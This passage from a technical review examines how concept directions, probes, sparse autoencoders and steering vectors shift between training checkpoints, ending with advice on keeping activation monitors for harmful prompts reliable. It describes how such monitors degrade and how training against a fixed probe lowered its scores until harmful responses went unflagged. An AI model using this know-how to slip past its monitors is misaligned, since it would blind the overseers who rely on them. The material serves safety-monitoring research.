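The branch trained on the old data made 4.4 of the 6.1 points gained in multiple choice. The large gains in mathematics came only with new kinds of text. Mathematical sources raised the mathematics score most, but instruction data without them also raised it, to 46.0. On the old data, that score fell from 28.5 to 27.0, a difference of only three questions out of 200. Because none of the branches kept a constant learning rate, the 4.4 points could come from the falling rate or just from more training. These results are all test scores. Walsh and colleagues didn't measure whether a concept direction turned, though the same branches could be used to test this.

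Keeping branches short limits the compute they need. Twelve runs of 50 billion tokens, three for each combination, would take about 15% as much compute as OLMo 2 7B's whole base training. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish language model that was branched with proportionally less compute. In its final phase, the learning rate falls, the share of masked words drops from 30% to 10%, and the data shifts towards high-quality Turkish. After 5,000 shared steps, the run splits into two branches that differ only in context length, 8,192 tokens against 1,024. This split added about 4.3% to the training compute. A difference between the two finished models can be attributed to context length, but the effects of the changes in learning rate, masking and data remain mixed together.

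### How data and learning rate interact

Data and learning rate schedule are likely to interact. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) covers more than 250 runs that continue from pretraining checkpoints, mainly of a 630-million-parameter model, with mathematical text as the new data. Within each comparison, every run used the same amount of new data, but some runs used it all at the end and others used it earlier, mixed with old data. When the learning rate fell throughout, mixing the new data in earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics, but when the rate was constant, saving the new data for the end gave the lowest loss.

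The paper explains the reversal with a simplified model in which the loss is quadratic and the new data trains some features that the old data doesn't. How much the model learns about those features depends on the learning rate summed over the new data. Suppose the new data makes up a quarter of all tokens, and the learning rate in the four quarters of the run is 4, 3, 2 and 1. The total is 1 if all the new data comes in the last quarter, and a quarter of 4 + 3 + 2 + 1, or 2.5, if it is spread evenly over the run. At a constant rate of 2.5, the total is 2.5 either way. Timing then affects only noise, and the new data removes the most accumulated noise when it comes last.

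The theory concerns loss, not the geometry of activations, and real networks don't have quadratic losses. But it gives a reason not to assume that the effect of new data measured at a constant learning rate would be the same under decay, because the same text can have less influence when it arrives at a low learning rate.

The experiments also suggest a practical way to separate the causes within one run, though four branches remain the better test. In all 19 sweeps, the best results came from keeping the learning rate high when the new data arrived and lowering it only over the last 10% to 40% of the period with new data. The data change and the decay therefore start at different times. If a concept direction turns when the new data arrives and then holds still during the decay, the schedule is an unlikely cause. If the direction turns only during the decay, the cause is less clear, because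 the model is still learning from the new data while the rate falls.

### Optimizer state and prompt format

Resetting the optimizer at a stage boundary can by itself move the weights. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients as well as the second moment. Suppose a parameter's gradient alternates between +1 and −1. With Adam's usual settings, the average settles at a magnitude of about 0.05, so each update is about 5% of the learning rate. After a reset, Adam uses only one gradient for the first update, which is therefore the full learning rate, nearly 20 times as large. A warm-up reduces the size of these early updates, but it also changes the learning rate schedule.

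There is little direct evidence on the effects of optimizer resets. Fu reports that restarting the optimizer at each stage made learning less efficient in preliminary tests. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with a single continuous run that introduces the target data near the end. The continuous run needed 2.8 to 9.9 times less target data, depending on the subject. The paper suggests this is probably because the continuous run neither resets the optimizer nor raises the learning rate again, but the experiment doesn't separate those two explanations. In a branched study, all copies should start the same way, either with the saved optimizer state or without it. If the original pipeline reset the optimizer at the boundary, an extra branch with old data and a reset would show how much the reset contributed.

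Janati and colleagues used such branches to narrow down the cause of a sudden loss of accuracy to the output layer. Their small transformers had learned modular addition before the loss. In five cases, they saved the model just before and just after the update that caused the drop, and swapped parts between the two versions. The old output layer still worked well on the new activations, but the new output layer failed on the old ones. Newly fitted linear decoders could read the answers from selected failed models with at least 98% accuracy, so most of the information was still there but the output layer no longer used it correctly.

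Janati and colleagues then went back to step 6,000 and trained matched branches. Calculating the loss more exactly prevented the collapse in all five runs up to step 100,000, while cutting the learning rate of the weights under Muon to a tenth didn't prevent it in any. Using exact gradients only for the damaging update didn't help either, so the problem had built up over many earlier steps. A researcher who branched just before the failure would have missed the numerical cause. Even in these tiny models, that cause doesn't explain every failure. When they added a normalization step, four new runs failed despite the more exact loss, this time because of updates to the embeddings, and much less of the information survived in some of these runs.

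SFT changes the prompt format along with the data. Using identical prompts at every checkpoint removes this difference from the measurement but not from training, because the model has still learned from thousands of conversations wrapped in a template. To isolate the template's effect, a researcher can train two branches on the same conversations, one with the template and one in plain text, and test both on the same prompts in both formats. If the harmfulness direction turns equally far in both branches, the template isn't the reason. If it turns only in the branch trained with the template, and only on prompts that use it, the model may have learned more about the template's markers than about harm.

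## What each explanation allows an interpretability study to claim

Interpretability studies commonly make four claims about changes between checkpoints. The table shows how each of the two explanations affects these claims, and the minimum evidence needed to support each claim.

| Claim | If the change is global | If the change is specific to the concept | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
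| The model learned the concept in this stage | Many concepts became easier to read, so the claim about this one fails | The activations carry more readable information about the concept, which the model may not use | Refitted probes that improve more than those for control concepts and beat a classifier that sees only the text |
| Post-training rewrote the concept | The concept has new coordinates and may mean the same as before | The concept's relations to other concepts changed | A larger turn than the controls' after alignment, plus a change in which inputs activate the concept or how it affects the output |
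| A jump in geometry marks a new ability | The optimizer or learning rate may have caused the jump | The representation changed, perhaps with no effect on behaviour | Behavioural tests at the same checkpoints, a jump that the controls lack, and an intervention that removes the ability |
| An old probe or steering vector still works | One map should repair all old tools | The map repairs the controls' tools but not this one | A direct test at the new checkpoint, on labelled examples for a probe and on outputs for a steering vector |

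To say that a stage's data caused the change, a researcher also needs branched training runs.

### Learning a concept in a particular stage

Suppose a refitted harmfulness probe improves from an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 during mid-training, and probes for five unrelated concepts also gain about 0.10. The model may well have learned something general, such as a better grasp of context, that makes all six concepts easier for probes to detect, but mid-training didn't teach it about harm in particular.

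A global change can also affect what the model computes. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* proves that, with the usual normalization, the next layer's weights can exactly compensate only for a rotation and a uniform rescaling. Stretching the whole space unevenly will therefore usually change the output at least slightly.

If only the harmfulness probe improves, the activations carry more information about harmful prompts, but that information may only be about which words the prompts contain. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, checked this on XSTest, a prompt set in which the safe prompts also contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Probes on four base models had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier had 0.728. On OR-Bench, the probes' lead shrank to between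 0.03 and 0.20. The same probe can therefore appear to detect harm on one test set but do little better than a text-only classifier on another.

Even a large lead, like high Concept Energy, doesn't show that the model uses the information.

### Rewriting a concept in post-training

Tsatsos also compared each base model with two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on text from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, which could suggest post-training had changed the models' concept of harm.

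But 38 control directions, built from the same prompts with labels unrelated to safety, turned about as far as the safety direction in the reasoning models. Most of these labels divided the prompts by topic. In three of the four model families, the safety direction turned farther than every topic control, but only by about 0.01 in cosine, or roughly one degree. This is good evidence that the turn wasn't specific to safety. The controls aren't fully independent, though, because 35 of them regroup the same eight sets of prompts and so span at most seven dimensions. Directions for verb tense or programming language would test more of the representation space.

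A change in a concept's direction also doesn't show that the concept's meaning changed. A direction's meaning depends on which inputs activate it and how later layers respond to it. If those layers rotate with the direction, its meaning can stay the same. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) reports that feature directions kept drifting after the features had acquired recognizable meanings and settled only late in training.

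*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) has better evidence of a specific change. In Llama 3.1 8B, the truthfulness direction was very similar in the base, SFT and Instruct models, while the base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the SFT and Instruct models. A rotation of the whole space would have changed both directions, so truthfulness serves as a control.

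The comparison has two weaknesses. Each model's refusal direction came from the layer and token position that worked best, so two directions may differ partly because their layers or positions differ. The base model also refused only 21% of harmful prompts, so there was less refusal behaviour to find a direction for.

The steering results are mixed too. These are the shares of prompts that each model refused:

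| Model | Harmful prompts: normally | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless prompts: base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99% | 79% | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the base direction transfers poorly. This is clearly true for Instruct, but the evidence for SFT is weak. Adding the direction to the SFT model caused refusals on 85% of harmless prompts, and the removal test is uninformative for SFT because removing even that model's own direction eliminated few refusals.

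They also copied activations between models while the models judged factual statements. Base-model activations almost always worked in the post-trained models, but copying in the other direction often failed. A simple rotation should have made copying fail in both directions. The asymmetry fits a model that can still use its old representations of facts and has added new ones.

Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders trained on base models to the chat versions. In Gemma 2 2B, the study picked the 64 base-model features whose activity rose most on harmful prompts in the chat model. A combination of these features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, and removing the combination lowered the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100%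 to about 10%. Only 5 of the 64 were also among the features whose activity rose most on harmful prompts in the base model.

Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed existing features. The intervention supports this, but the prompt format may account for some of the difference between the lists, because the researchers read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template and the base model's at a line break after the plain instruction.

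*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measures how far representations of people, places and other entities move and how much their relations to one another change. Both measures rose during SFT, which the paper takes as evidence against a purely global drift. These increases rule out a shift or rotation alone, but not an uneven stretch of the whole space.

### New abilities and jumps in geometry

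A jump in effective rank or in the angle of a direction is weak evidence of a new ability. A space can expand and compress without containing any concepts, as in Li and colleagues' toy model. Even a jump specific to one concept may have no effect on behaviour.

A model can also gain an ability without forming a new direction for it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studies backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. A direction computed only from the base model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. Fine-tuning had apparently changed later layers so that they respond to a signal that was already there. A study that measured only whether directions moved would have missed this change.

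Reinforcement learning might often produce changes of this kind. In a preliminary test, Tsatsos found that the activations of checkpoints trained only with reinforcement learning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the base model's. To link a jump to an ability, researchers need to test the model's behaviour at closely spaced checkpoints, then see whether undoing the change in representation removes the ability.

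### Reusing old probes

A rotated space can keep a concept intact and still break an old probe, but the angle has to be large. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, with means d widths apart. The AUROC is then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the direction turns by an angle θ and the prompts vary equally in all directions, an old probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation. With d = 2, a newly fitted probe has an AUROC of 0.92. An old probe still has 0.89 after a turn of 30 degrees, but only about 0.60 after 80 degrees.

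The turns that Tsatsos measured were small enough that probes trained on the base model still worked. On XSTest, the AUROC of a base-model probe used without retraining changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the reasoning models and −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. Truthfulness probes also transferred well. In Du and colleagues' tests, the base model's probe was at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate on the later models than those models' own probes, and it was often slightly more accurate.

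Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found many more failures. Duan trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then updated the models in up to twelve ways. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43%, and LoRA on a quantized model in 54%. The results also varied by subject:

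| Probe for | Median AUROC before the update | Share of tests with a drop of at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests in XSTest | 0.993 | 8% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | 36% |
| Private information | 0.848 | 57% |

The table does not establish that fine-tuning changed privacy far more than the other concepts, because the probes that failed most were also the weakest at the start. If a global change reduced every probe's separation by 20%, the formula above gives a fall from 0.993 to 0.975 for the XSTest probe and from 0.848 to 0.794 for the privacy probe. Only the second would count as a large drop. The change may also be partly specific to privacy, since fine-tuning on privacy tasks damaged the privacy probes most.

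XSTest probes held up well in both Duan's and Tsatsos's studies, so the choice of concept may explain part of their disagreement. It can't explain all of it, because *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary XSTest probes clearly deteriorated after small fine-tuning runs that taught refusal. The paper's alternative, which describes each activation by its similarity to a set of reference texts, lost at most 1.2 points on average in Qwen2.5 7B.

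A researcher can refit a broken probe or carry it over to the later checkpoint by mapping between the two checkpoints' activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A linear map plus a shift, fitted without labels, fully restored them in all nine cases, while a rotation corrected only about half of the drift. Duan likewise repaired all 111 damaged probes in a targeted test by realigning activations without labels. This suggests most of the damage was global, as long as the text used to fit the map didn't contain the monitored concept.

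Dingeto's result seems to conflict with Alpman and Altun's finding that rotations transfer probes better than flexible maps do. Dingeto worked with checkpoints of small models, while Alpman and Altun compared different models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Neither result shows which map is best between two stages of a large model, so it makes sense to test both kinds on labelled examples. A carried-over direction can work without closely matching the new model's own. On mathematics problems in Alpman and Altun's tests, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, yet the old probe kept about 95% of the above-chance AUROC.

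### Reusing sparse autoencoders

In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced activations in the chat version of Mistral 7B with reconstructions from an autoencoder trained on the base model. The model's loss was nearly the same as with an autoencoder trained on the chat model. The method failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed an unusual amount, and on activations with extreme lengths, which made up fewer than 1% of the total. Fine-tuning the Mistral autoencoder largely fixed the problem with long activations and used 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for training a new one.

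Galichin and colleagues found moderate losses across six model pairs. Switching from ordinary text to chat data raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and then switching to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the new text. Someone who compared only the original model on ordinary text with the chat model on chat data would have attributed that part to fine-tuning.

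Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a feature still means the same thing. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses one fixed autoencoder at every checkpoint and defines a feature's drift as the change in its average activation. Suppose a feature measures activation along the first axis, and a concept's activation is (2, 0). If the space turns by 60 degrees, the feature's value falls from 2 to 1 even though the concept is as strong as before. This matters less for reinforcement learning if it rotates the space as little as Tsatsos's preliminary test suggests. After SFT, researchers should align the activations before interpreting such a drop.

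Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, go further and transfer autoencoder weights between models of different sizes. They use a linear map plus a shift, so their method doesn't assume that the two spaces differ only by a rotation.

### Steering vectors and rotations between models

Steering vectors often work on related models, but with reduced effect. Du and colleagues' truthfulness vector from the base model steered the later models about as well as those models' own vectors, and some of Maruyama and Pace's directions from pretraining could still steer the finished Olmo 3. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained to improve mathematics on three chat models gave the corresponding base models 28% to 38% of the gain that the base models got from their own vectors.

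*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, from November 2026, tested steering between separately trained models. For each word, it computes the direction at a given layer that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word. It then fits a rotation between two models on some words and uses it to carry over vectors for others. Between language models, it used 6,000 words for the fit and 300 for the test, across 56 ordered pairs of models. It also carried vectors from language models to an image generator, and in both directions between language models and image classifiers that had never trained on text:

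| Transfer | Measure | Rotation | Best linear map | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between language models, late layers | Correlation with the effects of the receiver's own vector | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Language model to image generator | Images with the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Language model to image classifier | Rise in the target's relative score | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
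| Image classifier to language model | Rise in the target's relative score | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

The rotation recovered 92% of the best linear map's result between language models and 81% in the hardest image-generation test. The 92% is a ratio of two correlations, so it measures how well the pattern of effects on other words carries over, not how strong the steering is. Between language models and image classifiers, the rotation recovered about 85% of the linear map's effect but only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiver's own vector. The main tests used base models and single words, so they don't show that a direction for harmfulness or honesty would transfer equally well.

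Between language models, rescaling the axes along with the rotation raised the correlation to 0.77, almost matching the linear map's 0.78. Uneven stretching therefore explains most of the gap between the rotation alone and the linear map. Checkpoints from one training run start with shared coordinates, so steering vectors should be easier to transfer between them, but uneven stretching can still interfere.

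### Monitoring a model during further training

Developers who use probes to monitor a model should retest them after every round of fine-tuning, as Duan recommends, and at regular checkpoints if training continues. Dingeto's 1,500 steps come from small models, so they don't give a safe interval for large ones. The angle between old and new directions is a poor way to decide when to retest, because Tsatsos found no clear relation between the angle and the change in AUROC. If time is short, it makes sense to begin with probes that were weak from the start and those whose subject appears in the new training data.

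The test needs labelled examples in the format the deployed model receives, including harmless prompts that sound harmful and prompts that resemble the new training data. If the original labelled texts are still available, researchers can simply run them through the new checkpoint and retrain the probe. Carrying the old probe over is mainly useful when those texts are private or lost. Broad unlabelled text is then enough to fit the map between checkpoints, but a small labelled set is still needed to check the result. If the map restores other probes but one still fails, the model's representation of that probe's concept may have changed separately from the global change.

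The cut-off needs a separate check, because AUROC can stay high while a monitor stops flagging harmful responses. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training directly penalized what a fixed probe detected. Scores for harmful and harmless responses both fell until the probe no longer flagged the harmful ones, though the two groups remained separable.

The best data for setting a monitor's cut-off are recent harmless prompts from its actual use. Alpman and Altun carried a probe over to a new model and set its cut-off for a 5% false-alarm rate on a different prompt collection, but it raised false alarms on 31% of safe XSTest prompts. A probe trained on the new model did almost as badly, at 27%, so most of the error came from the choice of prompts. When they calibrated on safe XSTest prompts instead, the false-alarm rate was about 5%, and the carried-over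 probe caught 81% of unsafe prompts.

After several rounds of training, fitting a map directly from the original checkpoint to the newest one is also safer than chaining the maps from each round. When Alpman and Altun chained two maps between different models, the typical probe kept at least 95.7% of the above-chance AUROC it had with a direct map, but the worst kept only 47%.
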